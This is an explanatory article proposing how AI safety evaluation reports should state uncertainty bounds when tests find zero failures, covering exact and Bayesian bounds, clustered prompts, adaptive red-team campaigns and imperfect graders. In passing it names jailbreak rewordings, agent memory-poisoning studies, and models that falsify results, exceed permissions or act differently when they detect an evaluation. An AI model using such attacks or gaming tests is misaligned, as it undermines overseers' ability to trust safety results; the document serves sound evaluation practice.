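# Proposed standards for stating uncertainty bounds in AI safety evaluation reports

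## What a safety evaluation reports, and what a count of zero leaves out

An uncertainty bound in an AI safety evaluation report shows how often a model could still behave dangerously, given the tests evaluators ran. The bound matters most when the tests find nothing. Suppose a developer gives a model 500 harmful requests and it refuses them all. The developer can truthfully report a compliance rate of 0%, but a model that complies with one such request in 200 would still pass the same test about one time in twelve. Researchers have proposed that evaluators publish enough detail alongside the count for readers to see this uncertainty, and some public bodies have proposed the same in more general terms.

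### Evaluations, trials and model reports

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do harm. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Claude developer Anthropic, describes the basic procedure as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic, or a scoring rule, to its output. A short program can apply the rule when answers are clearly right or wrong. For free text, evaluators usually write a rubric that sets out scoring levels and the criteria for each, then have human graders or a second language model apply it.

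A failure is an output or action that the scoring rule counts as harmful, or as a success at a dangerous task. A model therefore fails a test of dangerous skills when it does the task well.

Evaluators can change a result a good deal by changing the scoring rule, even if the model stays the same. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, tied at 59% when they had to pick one right answer from several. When the test's designers required them to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company research laboratory, points out that a stricter judge, one that also flags borderline answers as harmful, produces a higher failure rate for the same model.

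A trial is one scored unit of testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines a trial in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a single attempt at a test item, which is one question or problem. By that definition, an evaluation with 100 questions and five attempts at each has 500 trials. Other evaluators use the word for a larger unit. In red teaming, where people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, it may make more sense to count a whole campaign of attacks as one trial.

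The public learns of these results through model reports, also called "system cards" or "model cards". A model report documents the safety testing of a newly released model, such as tests of whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. Developers write most of these reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that government AI safety institutes publish them too. A wider group runs the tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that deploy AI systems.

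*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, civil-society groups, the developer's own safety committees and future auditors among the possible readers of an evaluation report. Few of them can rerun the test, and some of them act on its result. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that crosses a "high" capability threshold needs robust safeguards before release, and evaluation results inform the decision on whether it has crossed. A zero on a test of dangerous skills is evidence that it has not. Samadi accepts that a public document has to compress the record behind such a decision, but says readers must still be able to retrace the main steps from the task to the result and from the result to the judgement of risk. A reader who has only "0%" cannot retrace how the task led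 to that result.

### Three kinds of test

Evaluators use the same arithmetic for every kind of test, but the conclusions they can draw from a count of zero depend on the test's purpose. The International Network treats capability evaluations, safeguard or red-team testing, and propensity evaluations as separate activities, and its best-practice document deals mainly with capability evaluations.

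Harmful-output tests measure whether a model complies with forbidden or manipulative requests. Evaluators give the model a set of these requests and score each answer for harm. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is among the most widely cited. A model that scores zero has refused the requests, but it may still be able to carry them out. It may also comply if a request is reworded. Kaur cites published attacks that put the request in the past tense, in another language, in an encoded form or inside a role-play. If the developer ran the test with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the zero is a result for the model and filter combined, and Samadi warns that readers may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the system around it.

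Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do a task at all, such as finding the fault in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a computer network. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can, because a determined attacker would do the same. This work, called elicitation, includes rewording the instructions, adding tools and allowing more computation or more attempts. A count of zero may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the evaluators elicited it badly, or that the model declined to try. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of published reports often cannot tell which explanation applies.

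A count of zero may also result from a faulty task. Anthropic advises engineers that a 0% pass rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task rather than an incapable agent. It suggests keeping a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. This advice comes from ordinary product work, where engineers choose tasks that a good agent should be able to do. In a test of weapons skills, the agent is much more likely to be incapable, so "most often" probably does not apply, but a reference solution is just as useful.

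The meaning of a low score also depends on how hard the test is. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators may read a poor score on a very easy test as clearly demonstrating that the model is weak at the skill. On a very hard test, a model could score zero because it fails at one step, even if it can do nearly all of the work.

Propensity tests examine whether a model misbehaves unprompted. Evaluators give it ordinary work in a setting where it could, for example, falsify a result or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does so. A model can be capable of misconduct without being inclined to it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new benchmarks for four tendencies, including risk aversion and a habit of commenting on matters outside one's knowledge, and finds that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their tendencies differ.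 These traits are milder than sabotage or deceit, but the finding is a reason not to use a capability score in place of a propensity score.

A count of zero is hardest to interpret in a propensity test. In a harmful-output test, the evaluator tries to provoke the behaviour, but in a propensity test the evaluator has to wait for behaviour that may be rare even in a model disposed to it. The model may also detect that it is being tested. The International Network cautions that behaviour may change when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may have detected the evaluation even if its output does not mention it.

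### Three reports that all read "0%"

Three hypothetical developers each run a harmful-output test, with 30, 520 and 3,000 trials respectively, and each publishes "0%". The table gives the highest failure rate still compatible with each result, calculated as a 95% upper bound for independent trials.

| Failures observed | Published rate | 95% upper bound | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% | 1 in 11 |
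| 0 of 520 | 0% | 0.57% | 1 in 174 |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The bounds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 95, even though the published figure is identical. Each bound shows how much danger the developer has excluded and is not an estimate of how the model really behaves. All three models may be harmless, and the one with 30 trials may be the safest of them.

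The table relies on the difference between an observed rate and an underlying rate. The observed rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials already run. The underlying rate is the share of trials that would fail if evaluators could repeat the same procedure forever. They can't observe it directly, and a short run of trials can easily miss it, just as ten rolls of a fair die will show no six about one time in six. Kaur calculates how often a test of 520 prompts would find no failures. A model with an underlying failure rate of 1% would have no failures in only 0.5% of such evaluations, while a model with a rate of 0.1% would have none in 59.4% of them. A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and very weak evidence against the lower.

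The underlying rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the settings as well as the model. The bound alone does not cover user requests unlike those in the test.

Evaluators can put an upper limit on the underlying rate in two ways, and the wording of the two is easy to confuse. A 95% confidence bound carries a guarantee about the method used to calculate it. If evaluators repeated the entire evaluation many times, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would lie at or above the true rate. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate lies below this particular bound.

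A 95% credible bound is a value that the true failure rate has a 95% probability of falling below, given the data and a prior distribution. The evaluator must first write down the prior, which expresses how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and then update it with the data. An evaluator who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and then sees 0 failures in 30 trials, gets a 95% credible bound of about 9.2%, close to the confidence bound of 9.5%. If she also counts 70 clean trials on an earlier version of the model as fully relevant, the bound falls to 2.9%. Treating those trials as fully relevant is a judgement, which readers can dispute only if she has stated it. The International Network accepts either approach, asking evaluators to report uncertainty as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.

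### What the proposals ask for beside the count

Some researchers already report a zero count as an upper bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test in which an automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components. Under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count", the paper gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% and compares it with a 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. It adds that the result does not show that the evaluator is free of false alarms and guarantees nothing about kinds of component that were not tested. A finer breakdown, which the paper labels descriptive, has 0 events in 54 units, which lowers the upper limit by more than half, to 5.4%.

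Taken together, the proposals ask evaluators to state four items with the raw count:

- The number of trials, because without it a reader cannot tell 0 of 30 from 0 of 3,000.
- The unit of trial (a prompt, a response, a task or a campaign), because an expert who adapts each of a hundred attacks to the last reply has run one campaign, and a bound that treats them as a hundred independent trials will look far tighter than it is.
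- An upper bound with its level and method, because 0 of 30 gives 7.4% at the 90% level and 9.5% at the 95% level, and readers can compare two bounds only if they know how the evaluators calculated each.
- The elicitation effort, meaning the attempts, prompts, tools, computing power and expert time that went into the test and whether safeguards were on or off, because an afternoon of plain requests and a month of expert attack can end in the same count.

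Kaur's reporting template, written for red-team results with no failures, includes versions of all four, along with many other fields. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of test items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a description of elicitation whatever the score, with no special rule for zero. Neither proposal requires much new work to count trials or failures. Kaur argues that a laboratory already has the data it needs when it runs the evaluation, which is surely right for the number of trials and the bound.

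Elicitation effort is harder to report well. An evaluator can list prompts, tools and hours, but no formula turns the list into a percentage, and someone with a better technique may later elicit capabilities the first team missed. Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

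## How to bound a failure rate after no failures

An evaluator who has seen no failures needs only the number of trials to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes this assumption about repeated answers to the same prompt, but calls it a practical approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

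### Deriving the exact bound

Suppose a model refuses all 520 requests in a test the size of AdvBench. If it fails each trial with probability p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 520 about 7.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.7% would do so about 2.6% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate between these two at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

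(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in n = 520 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.574%. Any model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934) for zero failures. For other counts, the bound is the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

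The bound doesn't require every prompt to be equally risky. Suppose half of the 520 prompts have a failure rate of 2% and the other half never cause a failure. The average rate is 1%, and the chance of a clean run is 0.52%, slightly less than the 0.54% if every prompt had a 1% failure rate. Uneven risk always makes a clean run less likely at a given average, so the bound still holds for the average rate over the prompts in the test. It doesn't hold for each prompt separately, because a single prompt could have a much higher rate.

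### The rule of three

Evaluators can approximate the 95% bound as 3/n without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is close to 3. For 520 trials, 3/n is 0.577%, and the exact bound is 0.574%. The approximation is always slightly too high, so it is conservative. The numerator is about 4.6 for a 99% bound and about 2.3 for a 90% bound.

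The gap between 3/n and the exact bound grows in small tests. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) show that for 20 trials the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. They recommend the rule for more than 30 trials. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials.

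A 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", made the rule of three well known in medicine. Louis had published on the same problem in a statistics journal two years earlier. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote about what they called zero numerators, such as a surgeon's perfect record or a vaccine trial with no major side effects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists know that their usual contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions.

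After no reactions in 167 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions about 78% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

Eypasch and colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, applied the rule to published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in each report. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single study. They could calculate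 bounds for other people's results because the reports gave the number of patients.

### Why the usual standard error fails

Many evaluation reports state uncertainty as a score plus or minus a margin. For a rate, the usual margin is 1.96 standard errors, which gives the Wald interval. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is estimated by the observed rate and n is the number of trials. With 26 failures in 520 trials, the observed rate is 5% and the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, which is reasonable.

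With no failures, the observed failure rate p is zero, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are also zero. The report would give the failure rate as "0% ± 0%" whether there were 5 trials or 5 million, because the formula estimates the spread from the observed results, which are all identical.

Software will often print this zero-width interval without a warning. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur, and that researchers then often report no interval. An evaluator who follows a general instruction to "report standard errors" could likewise print a margin of zero or leave the margin out.

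### Five methods applied to 0 of 520

Several methods give a usable bound when there are no failures, but their bounds differ. The table shows each method's 95% upper limit for 0 failures in 520 independent trials, with the rule of three for comparison. The last column puts the methods on a common scale by showing how often a model whose true failure rate equals that limit would have no failures in 520 trials.

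| Method | Upper limit | Roughly | Chance of a clean run at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 0.577% | 1 in 173 | 4.9% |
| Exact, one-sided | 0.574% | 1 in 174 | 5.0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 0.707% | 1 in 141 | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0.733% | 1 in 136 | 2.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.573% | 1 in 174 | 5.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.369% | 1 in 271 | 14.7% |

The two exact figures differ because one comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a run with no failures, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, but the standard formula still allows only 2.5% at the upper end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the derivation gives 0.707%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, give 3.69/n as the approximation for this case.

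The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, corrects the standard error by calculating it at candidate values of the failure rate p instead of at the observed rate. The upper limit is the value of p that lies 1.96 of its own standard errors above the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.733% for 520 trials. This differs a little from the exact two-sided limit because the method still relies on a bell-shaped approximation, which fits poorly near zero.

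The Bayesian figures are credible bounds, so they depend on a prior. Under the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability that the true rate exceeds p after n clean trials is (1 − p)^(n+1). This is the formula from the derivation with one extra trial, so the uniform prior and the exact one-sided method agree to two decimal places, even though the two bounds mean different things.

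The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. It assigns a 6.4% probability to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. A run with no failures rules out rates near 100% and leaves most of the remaining probability close to zero, so the bound is much lower than under the uniform prior.

Winkler and colleagues compare priors by treating each one as a record of imaginary earlier trials. The uniform prior is equivalent to one failure in two trials, and the Jeffreys prior to half a failure in one. That difference of half a failure would hardly matter if the real test had produced 50 failures, but when it produced none, the imaginary failures are the only ones in the calculation. Winkler and colleagues argue that "noninformative", as statisticians often call both priors, is the wrong label for zero counts because the choice between them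 changes the answer so much. An evaluator could make the bound as close to zero as she liked by choosing a prior from the same family with few enough imaginary failures.

### Stating the level, the sides and the method

The highest limit in the table is about twice the lowest, and an evaluator could truthfully call any of them a "95% upper limit". A reader who sees 0.37% in one model report and 0.73% in another might conclude that the first developer ran twice as many trials, when both ran 520.

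Researchers who use the same method can report different bounds. Kaur uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound and gets 0.57% for 0 failures out of 520. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which would give 0.71% for the same result. Kaur's reporting template specifies "Exact Clopper-Pearson at 95%", which either figure would satisfy.

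A report should therefore state the level, the method, whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, and the prior if there is one. This fits on one line: "0 failures in 520 prompts; 95% one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound 0.57%". If the line includes the count, readers can recalculate the bound by another method.

### Exact or Bayesian

The main argument for the exact bound is that its 95% guarantee holds for any true failure rate if the trials are independent. It also doesn't require the evaluator to choose a prior, which matters when a developer is testing its own model and would benefit from a low figure.

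Critics object that exact intervals are wider than necessary. Failures come in whole numbers, so no simple method can produce intervals that contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time for every possible rate. To guarantee at least 95%, exact intervals contain it more often than that. Agresti and Coull think statisticians are wrong to treat the exact method as the gold standard. They prefer the Wilson interval, which contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average but falls short of 95% for some rates near zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a two-sided interval from the Jeffreys prior for small samples.

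This objection is much weaker for a one-sided bound after a clean run. Suppose an evaluator reported a bound of 0.5% for 0 failures out of 520. A model with a true rate of 0.55% would have a clean run 5.7% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows. The same is true of any bound below 0.574%, including the one-sided Wilson limit of 0.518%, so no method with that guarantee can give a lower bound than 0.574%. An evaluator who reports a clean safety test has good reason to want the guarantee, even though average accuracy is a sensible goal for general statistical work.

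The exact bound's second limitation is that it uses only data from the current test. A Bayesian evaluator can include earlier evidence, and a credible bound gives the probability that the failure rate is below it, which is how most readers probably interpret a confidence bound anyway.

Earlier evidence can change the bound greatly. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues build a prior from experience with the old one. Its mean is the old agent's risk of 0.15%, and it puts 95% probability on risks below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no reactions, the 95% credible bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. The prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 imaginary patients. Almost all of the reduction comes from replacing the uniform prior's one imaginary failure with 0.042 of one, and the 28 patients make little difference.

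The 0.11% figure depends on the assumption that the new contrast agent resembles the old one. That may be reasonable for contrast agents, but a new AI model can differ from its predecessor in ways its developer did not intend. A prior based on the old model's failure-free tests would assume an answer to part of what the new test is meant to find out. A developer could publish the exact bound first, then the Bayesian bound with its prior and the reasons for it, so that readers who reject the prior could still use the exact bound.

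### Using the bound in further calculations

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as an estimate. Their example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false positive rate, but there had been no false positives before her result.

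If the test's false-positive rate was zero, Casey was certainly ill. If it was 3/13,000, the rule-of-three upper bound, the probability that she was ill was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues preferred to use the average of a Bayesian distribution that included expert opinion, which put the probability that she was ill at 5.3%. Using the upper bound made a serious illness look less likely, even though an upper bound sounds cautious. The same could happen with an automated monitor that watches an AI model for misconduct. If its operators assume the highest false-alarm rate compatible with its record, they will find a real alarm easier to dismiss.

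*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticizes the rule of three because its bounds become too pessimistic when evaluators combine them, a problem that exact bounds share. Suppose a safeguard has three independent parts, and each passes its own test of 520 trials without a failure. Combining the three exact bounds gives 1.71% for the chance that at least one part fails. But the chance of three clean tests depends only on the combined failure rate, and deriving a bound for that rate in the same way gives 0.574%. If evaluators publish the counts for each part, readers can calculate the combined bound correctly.

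### How rounding hides failures

A failure rate printed as "0%" may not mean there were no failures. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure (0.19%) and two failures (0.38%) both round to "0%". The exact one-sided upper bound is 0.57% for no failures, 0.91% for one and 1.21% for two, so a reader who takes "0%" to mean no failures could understate the bound by half.

In a test of 520 prompts, an extra decimal place is enough to distinguish one failure from none, because one failure would appear as "0.2%". In a test of 3,000 trials, however, one failure still rounds to "0.0%". So do four failures in 10,000 trials, although they raise the upper bound from 0.03% with no failures to 0.09%.

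For a severe harm, the difference between zero failures and one matters because a single failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and someone can examine that output to find out why. Developers can make clear whether any failures occurred by reporting the count as a whole number, such as "0 of 10,000" or "4 of 10,000".

### Lower bounds for very rare outputs

Repeated sampling is a slow way to study very rare failures, because an evaluator may need millions of answers to see one. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the model's true failure rate for a single fixed prompt.

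A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. There are far too many possible answers to list them all and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, so Nazeri and colleagues search only some of them. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, because unexplored answers can only add to the total. When the beginning of an answer is already harmful, they count every possible continuation as harmful too.

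To choose branches, the method compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and follows branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the lower bound is less useful but still valid. Nazeri and colleagues call such a bound "sound". Unlike a 95% confidence bound, it has no 5% chance of being wrong, though it still depends on the scoring rule.

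In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and scored an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. They allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no failures at any setting. At one of the more random settings, its two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 4.9%. The search gave a proven minimum failure rate of 0.00006%, or about 1 in 1.7 million, at the same setting. At the least random setting, the proven minimum was many orders of magnitude smaller, and the search also found no failures for Microsoft's Phi-4.

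The search shows that the failure rate is above zero despite the clean sample, and it produces harmful answers that developers can use in further training. It does not lower the upper limit of 4.9%, which is more than 80,000 times the proven minimum. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack.

Other researchers estimate rare failure rates across many prompts, or sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model to find failures faster. Nazeri and colleagues point out that these methods produce estimates without a formal guarantee. Their own guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and they leave extending it to a range of prompts for future work.

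## What counts as a trial: repeated samples, related prompts and imperfect graders

The exact bound of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts holds only if the trials are independent and the grader recognises every failure. Evaluators often sample the same prompt several times, write many prompts from one template or use a language model as the grader, and each of these practices can make the calculated bound too low.

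### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose evaluators give a model 40 hacking tasks, let it attempt each one 30 times and see no successes. If they count the 40 tasks as trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. If they count the 1,200 attempts, the bound is 0.25%, about 29 times lower.

The 7.2% figure is an upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model could solve at least once in 30 attempts, which is the useful measure when an attacker can keep trying. The 0.25% figure is an upper bound on the model's success rate per attempt, averaged over these 40 tasks only. It is correct for those tasks because fresh attempts at a fixed task are independent. It is wrong for hacking tasks in general because 1,160 of the attempts were repeats, which provide no information about other tasks. For example, suppose a model always solves 7% of such tasks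 and never solves the rest. Its success rate per attempt is 7%, but there is about a 5% chance that a random set of 40 tasks includes none it can solve.

The International Network defines each attempt as a trial. Evaluators who use this definition should also report the number of tasks, because readers need it to calculate the first bound.

Extra attempts reveal more about each prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety benchmark, sampling five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for one model and from 84 to 290 for the other, while the share of all answers that were failures barely changed. Among prompts with no failures in the five-answer run, 16% failed at least once in the longer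 run for the first model and 3.8% for the second. Five answers without a failure are weak evidence about a single prompt, since the upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%, compared with 2.0% after 150 answers without a failure.

### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can mix two units. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude 2*, describes an internal test that automatically scored the model on harmful prompts, with regular manual checks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported at the time that four of the 328 harmful prompts drew a response that the developers judged harmful.

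Kaur notes that, according to the card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts. It therefore scored 1,640 responses, but the four failures are a count of prompts. The prompt-level failure rate of 1.2% (4 of 328) is informative, and its two-sided exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, users receive responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

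Suppose Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful. The four prompts could then account for 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total, before allowing for sampling error. According to Kaur, the card reports that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one flagged case, which suggests that failures cluster on particular prompts. Anthropic could have settled the matter by reporting the total number of harmful responses.

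### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

If an expert sends 100 prompts in an adaptive red-team campaign and none succeeds, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 3.0%. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, which gives a bound of 95%.

The 100 prompts aren't independent because each depends on the replies before it. An expert who misreads an early refusal may spend the next 50 prompts on an approach that can't work, while a colleague with another idea might have succeeded in ten. To get a second trial, evaluators have to run the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no information carried over from the first run. Five campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 45%, and it takes 59 to bring the bound below 5%. These bounds apply to the chance that another such campaign would succeed, so they can't be compared directly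 with a failure rate per prompt.

Few developers could afford 59 expert campaigns. One campaign that fails to elicit a behaviour may still be stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent than 100 fixed prompts, if the same attackers nearly always succeed against a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. The binomial formula does not account for the attackers' skill, so evaluators must measure it separately.

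### Related prompts and the design effect

Benchmarks often contain families of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one request. A model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse the second, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of an unrelated request would. The intra-cluster correlation, r, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. It is 0 if outcomes within a family are no more alike than outcomes from different families, and 1 if all prompts in a family pass or fail together.

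Statisticians use r to calculate how much clustering increases the variance of a result. If a single outcome has variance v, the total number of failures in m independent prompts has variance mv. With correlation r, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts adds rv, and the variance becomes:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. If the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274.

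An evaluator could put 274 into the exact formula and get a bound of 1.1%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives 0.82% for the same correlation. The table compares these figures with the two extremes.

| Treatment of 0 failures in 520 prompts | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 520 | 0.57% |
| Beta-binomial model, r = 0.1 | 363 | 0.82% |
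| Effective sample size in the exact formula, r = 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
| Families pass or fail as a whole, r = 1 | 52 | 5.6% |

In the beta-binomial model, each prompt that passes lowers the probability that the next prompt in its family fails. If the average failure rate is p and the first i prompts in a family have passed, the next one fails with probability p(1 − r)/(1 − r + ir). With r = 0.1, the first prompt fails with probability p, the second with probability 0.9p if the first passed, and the tenth with probability 0.5p if the first nine passed. The product of the ten pass probabilities is the probability that a family has no failures, and raising it to the power of 52 gives the probability that the whole test has none. This is 5% when p is 0.82%. A family of ten prompts with no failures provides about as much evidence as seven independent prompts that all pass.

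### Why an effective sample size doesn't fit the exact formula

Kaur advises evaluators to calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound from the actual counts and report a beta-binomial or similar bound beside it. The Clopper-Pearson formula applies to a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is generally a fraction based on an approximation to the variance.

The variance is also the wrong measure for a zero count. A family with six failures increases it far more than a family with one, but either would make the count nonzero. The effective sample size is therefore too low here, counting each clean family as about 5.3 independent prompts instead of seven. The resulting 1.1% errs on the cautious side, so it would be wrong to call it "exact".

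The gap can be wider when families differ in size. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' stored memories, reports a count of 0 in 141 trials, spread over nine test configurations. Four configurations supplied 118 of the trials, and two supplied one each. If all trials are independent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 2.65%, which early drafts of the paper gave as a headline result. The published version puts effective sample sizes into the Wilson formula and gets 8.8% for a correlation of 0.1 and 41.7% for a correlation of 1. But at a correlation of 1, each configuration passes or fails as a whole, so the test amounts to nine independent trials, for which the Wilson limit is 29.9%. The effective-sample-size shortcut gives too high a limit because it treats the nine unequal configurations as only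 5.4 trials. The paper's main correction is still sound, since 29.9% and 41.7% are both more than ten times the early figure.

The same researchers had set a target of 20% or lower before the test. They later calculated that they needed at least 16 configurations with no events to reach it, and they describe the smaller design as a defect. More trials within the existing configurations would not have helped them reach the target.

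Evaluators also need a value for the correlation r. They can't estimate it from a clean run, because when every outcome is a pass, there is no variation to divide between families and prompts. They have to estimate it from a test that did produce failures, perhaps on an earlier model or with safeguards off, or assume a high value. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, found a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task in a pilot. If the 40 hacking tasks had the same correlation, the beta-binomial bound on the success rate per attempt for new tasks of the same kind would be 1.8%, seven times the 0.25% for independent attempts.

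The beta-binomial bound also depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary. Suppose all prompts shared a single outcome in one family in ten, chosen at random, and prompts in the other families were independent. The correlation would still be 0.1, but the bound for 52 clean families would be 0.63% instead of 0.82%. Evaluators should therefore state the statistical model as well as the value of r.

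Some researchers avoid choosing a statistical model by using a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks or prompts at random from the results and recalculates the rate each time. *ClawsBench* resamples tasks. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) resamples prompts for comparisons based on 50 prompts and 750 runs per condition, on the grounds that the prompt is the right unit of inference. The method works when some tasks have failures, but if every run passes, every redraw contains only passes and the result is the same "0% ± 0%" that the usual standard error gives.

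### When the grader misses failures

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%. If the model's true failure rate is θ, the grader flags outputs at a rate of 0.8θ. If it flags no outputs across 520 independent prompts, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.574%, so the upper bound on θ is 0.574% / 0.8, or 0.72%.

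For graders that also raise false alarms, researchers use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an output can be flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

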